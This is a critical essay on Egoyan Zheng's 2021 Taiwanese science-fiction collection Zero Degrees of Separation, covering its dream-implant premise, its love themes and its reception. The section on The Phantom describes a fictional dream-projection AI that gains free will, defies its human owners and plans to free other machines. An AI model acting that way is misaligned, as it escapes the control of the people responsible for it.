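# Egoyan Zheng's Zero Degrees of Separation (零度分離): Taiwanese stories of machine consciousness

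## The author, the book and the future it describes

*Zero Degrees of Separation* (零度分離) is a 2021 collection of science fiction stories by the Taiwanese novelist and poet Egoyan Zheng (伊格言), written as a book of journalism from the 23rd century. Its fictional author, a reporter called Adelia Seyfried, writes six long articles about people who tried to enter another mind or leave their own. Her subjects include a biologist who wants to talk with killer whales, a film star who decides to dream permanently, and a machine that rebels. Seyfried may be a machine herself.

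Rye Field and Mirror Fiction published the book in Taiwan in May 2021. The Books from Taiwan catalogue lists it at 368 pages and 142,000 Chinese characters, which would be about 92,500 words in English. A web search found no 2021 collection by Zheng called 與機器人同歌 (*Sing with Robots*); his collection from that year is *Zero Degrees of Separation*.

### Zheng's earlier books

Zheng's real name is Zheng Qian-ci (鄭千慈). According to a biography from Taiwan's Ministry of Culture, he was born in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, on 16 November 1977 and took his pen name from his favourite film director, the Canadian Atom Egoyan. He comes from a family of doctors and studied medicine for four years at Taipei Medical University before switching to Chinese literature, in which he took a master's degree at Tamkang University. Paper Republic's *Zheng Egoyan*, an entry in a database of Chinese writing, also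 lists a period in the psychology department of National Taiwan University. Both medicine and psychology influenced the 2021 book, in which one of the six pieces centres on a doctor, another on a psychoanalyst, and a third on a scientist who experiments on her own nervous system.

His first book, the story collection *Man in the Urn* (2003), drew directly on his medical years. The Ministry describes its stories as tales of love and loss amid illness and death, in prose that tries to combine the older beauty of Hokkien, which many Taiwanese speak at home, with modern Mandarin. Critics first grouped him with the nativist writers, whose fiction focuses on the land and local speech of Taiwan.

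He then changed genre with *The Dream Devourer* (噬夢人, 2010), a spy story set mainly in 2219. Its hero, K, is an android who passes as human in the intelligence service of a human world government while also working for an android liberation movement. He turns out to be the product of an experiment to make a third kind of person, neither human nor android.

Xi (2023), in *问世间“情”为何物* (roughly, "What in the world is love?"), treats this novel as the point where Zheng turned from nativist fiction to science fiction. Chen Hui-ling (陳惠齡) instead reads it as a kind of "science-fiction nativism", written by a generation that turned to futuristic plots because it had grown up with globalisation and new media. Huang (2021), in *Technology narratives in Contemporary Taiwanese Fiction (2000-2020)*, objects that this reading stretches the idea of the native soil without limit and neglects what the technology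 does in the story. The objection seems fair, since a novel with Indian cities on the sea floor has little to do with native soil. Still, the novel keeps a local element in K, who has no parents and cannot remember his own making. Xi connects him with the orphans who recur in Taiwanese fiction as symbols of the island's uncertain descent.

*Ground Zero* (零地點, 2013) is set in a much nearer future, two years after its publication. According to Books from Taiwan, the story begins on 19 October 2015, when a level-seven accident, the highest on the international scale, strikes Taiwan's No. 4 Nuclear Station and contaminates the north of the island while the government plays it down. Two weeks later, one of the station's engineers turns up in hospital with severe memory loss. The station was real, and Zheng took part in the movement against nuclear power. He called the book "active art", meaning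 that its readers were part of it.

The Egoyan Zheng Digital Archive (2017), a university project that Zheng authorised, also lists a 2011 book of poems, *Visiting Auntie Candy* from 2013 and a 2014 volume of essays on modern fiction. Zheng came to science fiction from literary writing, which is not unusual in Taiwan. Following the literary historian Chen Kuo-wei, Huang traces Taiwanese science fiction from Chang Hsiao-feng's 1968 story 潘渡娜, about an artificial woman, through Chang Shi-kuo's work in the 1970s and 1980s to the posthuman fiction of Lucifer Hung and Chi Ta-wei in the 1990s. Critics use "posthuman" for a condition in which technology has blurred the line between humans and other minds. After 2000, several mainstream literary novelists began to borrow the genre's devices, and Huang counts Zheng among them.

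Huang also observes that in older science fiction the invented machine opens the way to the future, while characters in the newer Taiwanese novels use it to get at the past. K, for example, uses a technique for turning dreams into images to find out what once happened to him. Huang's thesis came out a few months before *Zero Degrees of Separation* (2021), but the observation fits the book well, since the whole book is structured as a look back. A reporter in the 23rd century digs up old affairs, including a forgotten massacre that concerns a cult of the 2030s, only a decade or two after the book was published.

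### Implants and made-to-order dreams

The six pieces are set in the same future, which rests on one invention, the artificial biological neural network (ABNN). Books from Taiwan presents it as the next step after great advances in AI and cybernetics. The network is implanted in a person's central nervous system and widens the range of what they can be conscious of, so that they can have almost any imaginable experience at first hand. Someone using a film or a headset watches somebody else fall from an aeroplane, whereas the owner of an ABNN experiences falling.

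The consequences are mostly commercial. If an implant can deliver an experience, someone can design that experience in advance and sell it. In the book, an industry called dream projection does this. Its two respectable branches treat psychological illness and make entertainment tailored to individual customers.

Zheng's plots come largely from the more extreme uses of dream projection. One doctor is so alarmed by the illegal trade in projections that he or she turns to murder to stop it. Pornographic dreams are tailored to every erotic wish. The film star enters a permanent dream because she hopes to find perfect love there. The devices that project the dreams are themselves artificial intelligences, and this arrangement works until one of them develops free will.

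Zheng had already written about dreams as a technology in *The Dream Devourer*, but with nearly the opposite purpose. The androids in that book leave the factory at a physical age of eighteen and match humans in appearance, build and even genes. They differ only in their minds, and the manufacturers create that difference deliberately. They implant dreams that give each android the knowledge of its own serial number and production date. They also use a procedure called "dream purification", which leaves androids liable to feel sick in situations involving love or sex. Humans then treat weak emotion as the mark of an android, which is circular reasoning because humans weakened the emotion themselves.

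K's case is more extreme. Xi explains that the experimenters put K through thirteen implanted dreams and twelve simulated deaths, each death meant to dissolve the self that the previous dream had built. Fragments survive each time, and he eventually dies from having too many memories.

In that novel, a government or a manufacturer imposes dreams on others. In *Zero Degrees of Separation*, people choose and pay for their dreams, and the film star does not want to come back from hers. This changes the moral question, because K could ask who had tampered with him and why, whereas customers who chose their dreams have nobody to accuse. The old situation persists only for The Phantom, the dream projection AI that acquires free will, which is imprisoned and plans to liberate others like it.

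The love theme also carries over. Xi complains that *The Dream Devourer* questions whether humans have the right to draw a border between themselves and androids, but not whether feeling is the right place to draw it. K wants to love because he wants to be a real human being, so humanity remains the standard. In *The Archaeology of Posthuman Love*, the literary scholar David Der-wei Wang (2022) attributes much the same conviction to Zheng as author of the later book, writing that for Zheng love is the most wondrous variable that separates humans from non-humans. Eleven years on, the 2021 stories draw the border in roughly the same place, but show it being crossed far more often.

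### A false book inside the real one

Xi also notes that Zheng uses annotations in the earlier novel to build a system of pretended knowledge around the androids and their dream machines. In *Zero Degrees of Separation*, Zheng extends the pretence to the entire volume, which opens with a publisher's statement and a foreword, followed by Seyfried's six articles and an interview, all of them invented. Critics call such writing metafiction, fiction that draws attention to its own making. The reportage form also lets Zheng leave gaps and contradictions that a conventional narrator would have to resolve, because a reporter writes after the event, having spoken to the survivors.

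Wang's essay supplies English titles for five of the six articles:

- "Say I Love You Again", which comes first, is about a biologist who experiments on her own nervous system in the hope of communicating directly with killer whales.
- "The Dream Projection AI Uprising Against Humanity" tells of The Phantom and its plan.
- "The Masaki Nikaido Virtual Idol Scam" follows a psychoanalyst who falls in love with a virtual idol.
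- "Lights in the Mist" deals with Global Consciousness, the cult of the 2030s, and with what the survivors of a slaughter still believe.
- "The Rest of My Life" concerns an actress and a director, a couple who will accept nothing less than perfect love.

The remaining article is the one about the doctor who kills to halt the illegal dreams.

The interview at the end is part of the plot. In it, a reporter talks with a magnate of virtual pornography about how people put their dreams into practice, and Wang says the conversation builds to a shocking disclosure that reopens the book's argument about love and dreams. Wang compares Zheng's works to Rubik's cubes and Russian nesting dolls. The comparison to nesting dolls fits here because the interview is inside Seyfried's book, which is inside Zheng's book and has the same title.

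### Six degrees, and zero

The foreword explains that title through the small-world experiment, which the American social psychologist Stanley Milgram devised in the 1960s to find out how many acquaintances it takes to connect two strangers. He asked volunteers, many of them in Nebraska, to get a folder to a stockbroker in Massachusetts whom they did not know. Each could pass it only to somebody they knew personally who seemed likelier to know the man, and that person had to do the same. In the version that Milgram published with Jeffrey Travers in 1969, 64 of 296 folders arrived, after passing through a little over five go-betweens on average. Five go-betweens make six steps, hence the phrase "six degrees of separation".

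On that scale, a friend is one degree away. Knowing many people can bring a stranger from six degrees down to three or two, but two different people are always at least one degree apart, however well they know each other. A person is at zero degrees only from themselves, so two people could reach zero only if whatever makes their minds separate were removed. In Zheng's book, "zero degrees of separation" is the name for a moment when that happens.

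Several of the characters pursue this literally. The actress and the director in "The Rest of My Life" cannot bear a love that is merely good enough, one that "also counts as love". They experiment on their own neurobiology, and Wang reports that they do not hesitate to give up their lives as human beings for the result.

The biologist in "Say I Love You Again" tries to close a wider distance, the one between humans and another species, and neglects her son while she works to become more like the orcas. At the climax, when the change in her nervous system is nearly complete, she suddenly tells him that she loves him. The words are human, but she says them in the language of killer whales. She has grown closer to the orcas and further from her son, and Wang finds happiness and the end of happiness impossible to tell apart in the scene.

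The cult and the pornographer both want to reach zero degrees of separation, but by opposite means. Books from Taiwan calls Global Consciousness an environmental cult. Wang describes it more fully as a church against belief, which tries to purge every notion of divine will and every philosophy of transcendence. It also distrusts human reason, and it wants its members to become a cleaner species. Its survivors propose to reach zero degrees by cutting the body off from the soul. The pornographer accepts the body and offers fantasy and pleasure, tailored by the best dream technology on the market.

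His method is easier to sell, but a dream built entirely to the customer's order may have nobody else in it. Unless the lover the machine supplies also has a mind, the distance in such a dream is zero by Milgram's count only because everyone is at zero degrees from themselves.

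## The artificial minds: a rebel machine, a virtual idol and perhaps the narrator

The Phantom is a machine with a will of its own, while Hazuki Haruna, the virtual idol in another of the stories, may have no inner life at all. Adelia Seyfried, who reports on both, could be a machine too. The people who deal with them cannot check from the inside whether they think. Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, discussed this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). On the strictest standard, he wrote, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. He added that the same standard would leave each of us unsure about other people, and that we get round this with a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Zheng's zero degrees of separation would meet the strict standard, but anyone further away has to judge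 by what the other being does.

### The Phantom

The Phantom starts out as equipment, and neither Books from Taiwan nor Wang describes how it comes to have free will. It projects made-to-order dreams, so it presumably has to work out what each customer fears and wants. Working with other people's desires seems a likely way for it to develop one of its own, though this is a guess about the story's logic.

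Free will of this kind does not show that The Phantom is conscious, because a machine could start pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, and resist anyone who got in the way, without feeling anything. The Phantom's plan to liberate other machines is better evidence of consciousness. To form that plan, it must think that it and the other machines are the same kind of thing, and that the others would be better off free.

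It is unclear whether they would be. If the other projectors have no will yet, they cannot notice that they are captives, and the Phantom would have to wake them before it could free them. It would then be making more beings like itself, which is close to reproduction. Seyfried's title for the article, "The Dream Projection AI Uprising Against Humanity", reflects the human point of view, since the industry makes its money by selling dreams and could hardly let its projectors go.

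The Phantom is already a prisoner in the exchange that Wang quotes. It is contemptuous of humans until somebody asks it a question to which it has no reply: "You have no desire to reproduce, so are you not capable of love?"

K, the android in *The Dream Devourer*, accepts a test of this kind because he wants to be human. The Phantom looks down on humans and has no obvious reason to care whether it meets their standard, so its silence is surprising.

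The question implies that The Phantom cannot love because it does not want to reproduce. This assumes that only a being that wants to reproduce can love, which is false as it stands. Many people who have never wanted children love their partners, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes.

A more careful questioner could appeal to ancestry instead of desire. Biologists commonly explain attachment between mates, and between parents and young, as something that helped offspring survive. People who don't want children still inherited the capacity for attachment from ancestors who had children, whereas The Phantom has no such ancestors. This argument avoids the counterexamples, but it explains only how humans came to love. Love might still arise another way, just as aircraft can fly with wings that engineers designed rather than wings that evolved.

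Turing answered the blunter form of the claim, that no machine will ever do things such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He remarked that people usually offered no support for it, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. In Zheng's future, people would have had reason to generalise in the same way from every dream projector before The Phantom.

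In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes love as a disinterested concern for the good of a particular beloved, for whom no substitute will do. Love in this sense does not require a wish to reproduce. The Phantom's plan to free the other machines seems to show disinterested concern, provided that it wants them free for their own sake and is not simply recruiting allies. The plan is weaker evidence that The Phantom cares about any particular machine. Frankfurt separates love from charity because a person devoted to helping the poor may not mind which poor people they help, and The Phantom could be similarly indifferent to which machines it frees. The plan is therefore decent evidence of solidarity, but it leaves uncertain whether The Phantom loves anybody.

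Its silence is weak evidence too. A machine that had played thousands of love dreams could probably have produced a fine speech about love, which would have proved nothing. The Phantom may say nothing because it has no love to report. It may also find the question insulting, see no point in confiding in its captors, or have looked in itself for something like love and been unable to tell whether it was there. Wang contrasts the silence with the disdain, as if The Phantom's confidence fails at that point. But he also notes that the human survivors in "Lights in the Mist", who are eloquent about their unbelief, cannot explain where sentience comes from or how it is connected with love, and nobody in the book concludes from this that they lack both.

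### The virtual idol

A virtual idol is a pop star who exists as an animated character. The best known, Hatsune Miku, appeared in Japan in 2007 as the face of a singing-voice synthesiser, and in 2018 a Tokyo man, Akihiko Kondo, held a wedding ceremony with her. Kondo knew that Miku was a character. Other virtual idols have a hidden performer, whose voice and movements drive the figure on the screen. Fans of those idols are responding to a real mind, but it is the performer's.

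In "The Masaki Nikaido Virtual Idol Scam", a psychoanalyst falls madly in love with Hazuki Haruna. Wang says that the main character willingly and without regret gives her life to a lover she meets in dreams. The English version of Wang's essay calls the main character "she", and Masaki is more often a man's name, so Nikaido and the psychoanalyst may be different people.

The victim is a psychoanalyst, and analysts learn to expect that patients will often fall in love with them. Freud explained this as transference, in which the patient redirects feelings about earlier figures, such as parents, onto the analyst. But in his 1915 paper on transference-love, he declined to call such love false, because he thought all love repeats old patterns. By that reasoning, the psychoanalyst could know exactly what she was projecting onto Haruna and still be in love with her.

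Neither Wang nor Books from Taiwan explains how the scam deceives its victim. Haruna is a virtual idol, so the lie cannot simply be that she is virtual. Perhaps the victim believes that Haruna recognises her, when Haruna shows every customer the same affection. A scam needs someone who gains by it, so at least one conscious mind, the swindler's, is probably behind the idol.

According to Wang, the main character asks herself whether she fears a life without love or one without companionship. The two would require different things of Haruna. People can love the dead, or singers who have never heard of them, without getting anything back. Frankfurt even allows love for a country or a tradition. So the psychoanalyst's love could be real even if Haruna had no experiences. It would be hard to say what caring for her involved, though, since nothing could go well or badly from her point of view.

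Companionship requires someone else, so if Haruna has no inner life, the psychoanalyst has been alone the whole time. She may have felt that she had company and been unable to tell the difference, as can happen in a dream. Her lack of regret suggests either that loving was enough for her or that she has stopped caring whether anyone was there. The first seems a reasonable choice, but the second is more worrying because the swindler would want her not to care.

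Taiwanese fiction already had artificial lovers. In *Virtual Love in the Posthuman Age*, Chiang compares Ping Lu's "Record of Artificial Intelligence" (1989) with two stories that Chang Shi-kuo published in 1993, "Golden Silk Dress" and "Portrait of Jenny". All three are about human men and mechanical women. Ping Lu, a woman, and Chang, a man, had written an experimental novel together in 1992, but Chiang finds that they treat this subject very differently and thinks the gap between the sexes has only grown since. Chiang also thinks the stories predicted today's solitary generation, which refuses to have children. If asked the same question as The Phantom, much of that generation would also have to admit that it has no desire to reproduce.

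In *Cancellation or Redeployment*, Li En-chi (李恩齊) divides Taiwanese science fiction about AI into an older and a newer phase. Writers in the older phase asked whether machines could feel as humans do and whether technology would strike back. Li credits Lin Hsin-hui with starting the newer phase in *Human Glitches* (2020) and *Contactless Intimacy* (2023), which examine what happens to human feeling once technology turns it into a commodity. The AIs in Lin's books are feminine, and humans can redeploy them at will.

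Zheng's collection came out between those two books and belongs to both phases. The Phantom's story raises both of the older questions. In the idol story, somebody is exploiting the human's feelings, which suggests that Lin was not the only writer to make the shift Li describes.

### Who is Adelia Seyfried?

The fictional publisher's statement at the front of the book is dated 2284 and raises a problem about the author's age. Most of the articles date from the middle and late 23rd century, which fits a journalist still working in 2284. But the article about the cult implies that Seyfried interviewed people in the 2030s. A reporter who was twenty in 2039 would be 265 in 2284. The editors say they have met her but cannot verify her account.

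The obvious explanation is that Seyfried is an AI. A program need not age, so she could have interviewed the cult's survivors in one century and The Phantom's captors two centuries later. Her meeting with the editors is a weak objection, because machines in this world can deliver almost any experience. A stronger objection is that nobody keeps software unchanged for 250 years. An AI that its owners had rebuilt many times since the 2030s might share little more than a name with the one that did the early interviews.

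She might instead be a human with an altered brain. Books from Taiwan says that she "may or may not have an unusual neural implant", and describes her as a journalist with a gift for getting inside the minds of her subjects. In Zheng's future, the implants arrive only in the 23rd century, so they could not have kept a reporter from the 2030s alive until then. But if an implant gives first-hand experience of nearly anything, a journalist born in the 2220s could have experienced sitting opposite a cult survivor in the 2030s. She would then be honestly reporting a conversation she never had. This would also explain her gift for entering other minds, but the accuracy of the article would depend on whoever designed the experience.

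She may instead have made the interviews up. The editors' admission fits this explanation, and it also fits a variant in which several reporters have shared one byline and the editors have met only the latest. But this explanation would fit almost any evidence, because a dishonest reporter can give an invented interview any date and claim to be any age.

Zheng used a similar narrator the following year in the short story 向死而生 ("Being-toward-Death", 2022). An art critic in the 23rd century recalls a celebrated artist, Frenco, who announces in November 2253 a work made mainly from a nerve-like organism, which thirteen secret volunteers are to "experience". The critic assumes that readers have heard of Frenco, and asks those who have not whether they are sure they can trust their memory and senses. The critic also promises that personal feelings never affect a professional judgement, shortly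 after revealing that Frenco is a former close friend. The story therefore gives reasons to doubt both the narrator and the reader. Seyfried's editors could be in a similar position, since the only evidence that they met her is their own word.

Which explanation is best depends on whether the early interviews took place. If they did, the strongest explanation is that Seyfried is an AI, because no implant in the book is known to prolong life. Otherwise, she could be an ordinary woman with an implant, or a liar, and the editors cannot find out which.

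The opening pages raise the question of whether Seyfried is a machine, but they publish her work anyway, without first requiring her to prove that she can love. The Phantom is not treated the same way. Readers know it only through Seyfried's article, so if she is an AI, a human audience is learning about one machine's silence from another machine.

### The interview with Adolfo Morel

The pornography magnate in the closing interview is called Adolfo Morel. Wang does not say what the conversation reveals, but since the revelation concerns love and dreams, it may have more to do with Morel's business than with Seyfried's identity.

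Morel's name looks like a deliberate combination of the first name of the Argentine novelist Adolfo Bioy Casares and the surname of the inventor in his novel *The Invention of Morel* (1940). In that book, a fugitive hiding on an island falls in love with a woman called Faustine, who ignores him. He discovers that she and her friends are projections. The inventor has recorded a week of their lives with a machine that captures all the senses, kills the people it records and replays the week for ever. He believes that a copy complete in every sense must also have a soul, but the fugitive cannot tell whether this is true, because the images never notice him.

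The fugitive studies Faustine's movements and then records himself beside her, so that a stranger watching the two images would take them for lovers. As he dies, he asks anyone who can build a better machine to let him enter her consciousness. This would leave zero degrees of separation between them, though she may have no consciousness to enter. Zheng's Morel has customers who would pay for the same thing.

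## How critics and prize juries received the book

*Zero Degrees of Separation* won one of seven Golden Book Awards at the 2021 Taiwan Literature Awards, which the National Museum of Taiwan Literature organises. According to the Ministry of Culture's *Novel "Farewell" wins Annual Gold Book Grand Prize* (2021), there were 235 entries and a shortlist of 30. The grand prize went to Chung Wen-yin (鍾文音) for *Farewell*.

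The other Golden Book winners included poems by Lo Chih-cheng, Chang Hsiao-hung's study of the novelist Eileen Chang, and a book about illness by Ping Lu, whose 1989 story about a mechanical woman was discussed earlier. Another speculative work also won, Huang Chong-kai's novel *The Formosa Exchange*, in which the people of Taiwan and Cuba change places overnight. The award suggests that Taiwan's literary establishment was comfortable with science fiction, at least when literary novelists wrote it. It doesn't show how the judges understood Zheng's stories, because the ministry announced the result without their reasons.

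Books from Taiwan also credits the book with a "2022 Taipei Book Fair Award", but does not specify a category or whether the book won or was only shortlisted, so of the two awards, only the Taiwan Literature Award is clearly a win. The fair gives prizes for fiction, non-fiction, and children's and young adults' books. According to the Taipei Times' *Winning books share colonial history theme*, a report on a later year's prizes, eligible books must have first appeared in Taiwan between October of one year and September of the next. Under those rules, a story collection from May 2021 would have qualified for the 2022 fiction prize.

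The Taipei Times (2021) called Zheng's book "an apocalyptic sci-fi work on artificial intelligence" in its list of Taiwan Literature Award winners. That description fits the article about The Phantom but not most of the others. The biologist, the actress and the cult are all trying to change human minds, and civilisation still functions in 2284, with publishers and a pornography industry.

### Wang's case for love

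Wang reads the book as much more private. He contrasts Zheng with the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, who writes about the emergency before civilisation collapses, and with Chan Koonchung, who writes about conspiracies carried out in the open. He calls Zheng's plots "involutionary" and recursive, meaning that they turn inwards and keep folding back on themselves, and he thinks any questions they raise about history, politics or gender lead back to an intimate relationship.

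He takes his theory of science fiction from the critic Seo-Young Chu, who argues that the genre deals with real things that ordinary realism has trouble representing, and that its basic unit is the lyric metaphor. A poet may write that two lovers are one person. A science fiction writer can make that literally true and then work out what happens to them. This describes Zheng's method well. "The woman of my dreams" and "I would give my life for you" are clichés in a love song, but the dream projection industry sells the first as a product, and the buyer may literally have to give up their life for it.

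The theory explains why love comes up so often in the book. Wang also claims that Zheng treats love as what separates humans from non-humans, but the theory supports this claim less well.

Among the fish-eating orcas off the Pacific coast of North America, the populations that biologists have studied longest, sons and daughters stay with their mother for life. In 2018 a female known as Tahlequah carried her dead calf for 17 days. Scientists disagree about whether to call this grief, but it shows at least strong attachment. The biologist in "Say I Love You Again" has neglected her son to become more like an animal whose sons never leave their mothers. When she finally tells him in the orcas' language that she loves him, her human love may have survived the change in her nervous system. Or the change may have made her able to say it, in which case the orca part of her is the better mother.

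The actress and the director pose a different problem for the idea that love makes people human. They are the couple who care most about love, and love is why they are among the characters most willing to stop being human.

Wang also writes that every story sets up an argument about love, but he discusses only five of the six, leaving out the one about a doctor who kills to stop illegal dreams. Love could well come into that story, since illegal dreams presumably include love dreams. But its central question seems to be whether a doctor may kill some people to protect others, which is a problem of medical ethics that doesn't depend on love.

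A weaker version of Wang's claim still holds. Love could be a variable that Zheng measures in every kind of mind, without being unique to humans. The Phantom's value would be unknown, the orcas' might be high, and some of the humans' would be low. Wang's conclusion is closer to this version. He asks whether love is a miracle, the perfection of a made-up dream or the most mysterious part of being human, and says that Zheng leaves the question open.

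Wang ends by quoting the dramatist Tang Xianzu's preface to *The Peony Pavilion* (1598) on the unknown source of love. Another line of the preface, in which Tang asks why love in a dream should not be real, is even closer to Zheng's subject. The play's heroine falls in love with a young man in a dream, dies of longing and returns to life through his love. However, the young man exists and has dreamed of her too, an assurance that Zheng's customers do not have.

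Wang's essay is not quite an independent review. The English version came out in September 2022 on Books from Taiwan, a Ministry of Culture site that presents Taiwanese books to foreign publishers. The essay doesn't criticize the book. Wang has also written at length on lyricism in modern Chinese literature, so he was likely to notice love first. This doesn't make him wrong, but a critic with different interests might have given the doctor more space.

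### Xi's complaint about feeling

Xi, writing about *The Dream Devourer*, borrows from Wang's work on lyricism but reaches a less flattering conclusion. Both focus on *qing* (情), which can mean feeling or love but also people's actual circumstances. Xi admires Zheng for bringing *qing* into Chinese-language science fiction, which has often been used to teach readers science, but complains that the novel looks posthuman while remaining attached to an old idea of humanity.

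The argument depends on a distinction between technology and philosophy. A story can be full of androids and implanted dreams and still treat human beings as the standard for judging everything else. Philosophical posthumanism rejects that view. Xi follows the critic Louise Westling in defining it by two questions: how technology may take people beyond the limits of their bodies, and where people belong among other living things once the border between human and animal is gone.

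Xi's best evidence is a scene in which the human government punishes android political prisoners by making their minds regress, in the worst cases until they behave like wild beasts. The human spectators feel sick, entranced or both, but only K, the android hero, is revolted by the punishment itself. Xi points out that the scene seems to favour the android because it shows K to be more humane than the humans, who fail to meet their own standard. The standard itself is never questioned. In Xi's phrase, K gives humanity a "sentimental education". The androids have no civilisation of their own, but share in the human one and want fair treatment from the people in power.

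Xi also worries about how K came to feel so much. K's makers hoped that a new kind of person, richer in feeling than humans or androids, would end the hatred between the two. But K is a product of dream technology. Xi asks whether, if the plan had worked, human nature would have saved itself or technology would have won. With enough experiments, engineers might be able to copy feeling.

The novel can be defended on the grounds that a writer can give a character a longing to be human without sharing the character's view of humanity, and K's longing ends badly. Xi partly concedes this, since the last part of the article is about how love fails to rescue anyone. Zheng himself seems wary of feeling for its own sake. In a 2017 newspaper interview that Xi quotes, he discussed Milan Kundera's remark that a novelist is born from the ruins of his own lyrical world. Zheng took this to mean that a writer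 must first be lyrical and then destroy that lyricism, because some kinds of depth are possible only afterwards. Wang ends his essay on the later book with a similar image, of survivors who pick up the wreckage of a love that may have been imaginary.

Xi's two charges don't apply equally to the 2021 stories. The charge of human-centredness is weaker for them than for *The Dream Devourer*. The Phantom despises humans and has no wish to join them, and K could never have said the same of himself. The killer whales, unlike the androids, also have a way of life that owes nothing to people. Different groups have their own calls and hunting habits, which the young learn from their elders, and the biologist has to go to them. Zheng uses the whales to take up the question about animals, which is part of Xi's account of posthumanism but which *The Dream Devourer* mostly leaves alone.

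The worry about technology has become more serious. K's capacity for love came from one secret experiment, whereas the actress trusts a whole industry to supply perfect love. If she is satisfied, it is hard to say whether she has found love or bought a copy of it, and she may have no way to check from inside a permanent dream.

### Posthuman and Neo-Baroque

Academic critics have also placed *Zero Degrees of Separation* in a line of experimental Taiwanese fiction that uses science fiction without quite belonging to it. The line begins with Chang Ta-chun's "Those Who Mourn" (1984) and includes Chu T'ien-wen's "Fin-de-siècle Splendor" (1990), two recent novels by Lo Yi-chin, and Chi Ta-wei's *The Membranes* (1996), whose heroine turns out to be a brain living an invented life. According to these critics, such books stop treating humans as the fixed centre of a story and unsettle other categories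 such as nation, gender and genre.

These critics also use the term Neo-Baroque. Baroque artists of the 17th century liked mirrors, illusions, and pictures that seem to spill out of their frames. The Italian semiotician Omar Calabrese argued in the 1980s that contemporary culture had recovered this taste for instability, with fragments and labyrinths favored over settled wholes. Zheng's book has many of these features, including false front matter and a title that belongs to two books.

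The label alone would fit a great deal of metafiction. It becomes more useful through the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, whose book on the Baroque, *The Fold* (1988), is mostly about Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Leibniz thought the world consists of simple, mind-like things called monads. Each monad reflects the entire universe from its own point of view, but none can affect another, because monads "have no windows". They seem to interact only because God arranged in advance for their perceptions to agree.

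A made-to-order dream is much like one of Leibniz's monads, in that it contains a whole world and nothing gets in. But Leibniz's God keeps all the monads in agreement, whereas a dream company has no reason to make one customer's dream agree with anybody else's. Two people could each dream of a perfect marriage to the other, and the marriages need not match. To reach zero degrees of separation, the dreams would need windows, which Leibniz said monads could not have.

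This reading and Wang's are in some tension. If the book displaces human beings from the centre, it is odd that so much of it is about love, the feeling people most often cite as proof of their humanity. The two readings may concern different aspects of the book. Its form displaces the human, since the narrator could be a machine and the documents cannot be trusted. But the narrator mostly chooses to report on love among humans, or between humans and something else, and a machine that wanted to understand people might well choose the same subjects.

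Academic critics have also made a political claim for these experiments, arguing that they turn Taiwan from a dangerous geopolitical backwater into the centre of an imagined posthuman future. *Ground Zero* clearly puts the island at the centre, with its accident at a real Taiwanese power station. The case is harder to make for *Zero Degrees of Separation*, whose characters have names like Adelia Seyfried, Masaki Nikaido and Adolfo Morel. Still, a Taiwanese writer's decision to invent a future in which nationality hardly matters could be seen as political.

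### Translation and later work

Few readers outside the Chinese-speaking world can join these arguments. In *Translating Taiwanese Science Fiction*, Yang (2020) describes translations as few and irregular, discussed by academics but mostly ignored by the general market. Commercial demand is so low that translators can hardly make a career of the genre. Zheng has done better than many. The scholar Mingwei Song included three chapters of *The Dream Devourer* in *The Reincarnated Giant* (2018), a Columbia University Press anthology in which Zheng was one of only two Taiwanese authors. The University of Leeds featured Darryl Sterk's translation of an extract from *Ground Zero* in its series on Chinese writing. Books from Taiwan offers an English sample of *Zero Degrees of Separation*.

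The University of Leeds' *February 2021* (2021) also lists Zheng as shortlisted for two international prizes, the 2007 Man Asian Literary Prize and the 2008 Frank O'Connor award for short stories. Zheng was probably only longlisted for both. The O'Connor judges did not choose a shortlist in 2008 and gave the award directly to Jhumpa Lahiri.

Zheng again chose a 23rd-century setting and a kind of non-fiction as his model for "Being-toward-Death", his 2022 story about the artist Frenco. He subtitled it a possible miniature history of art. This time the subject is how an artist's work is received. The narrator, a critic, recalls that the public has argued for years over whether Frenco broke the law, ruined other people's lives or sold his soul, but insists that the work opened a new era.

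The critic then describes the invitation to the launch, a hologram from a projector the size of a die. Frenco stands on a frozen lake in front of a dead cicada as big as a hill. The cicada's species spends seventeen years underground and then a few days in the air, and Frenco says he has been preparing his work for seventeen years. Only the thirteen volunteers will be able to experience it. The story ends with the invitation, before any of them has experienced the work.
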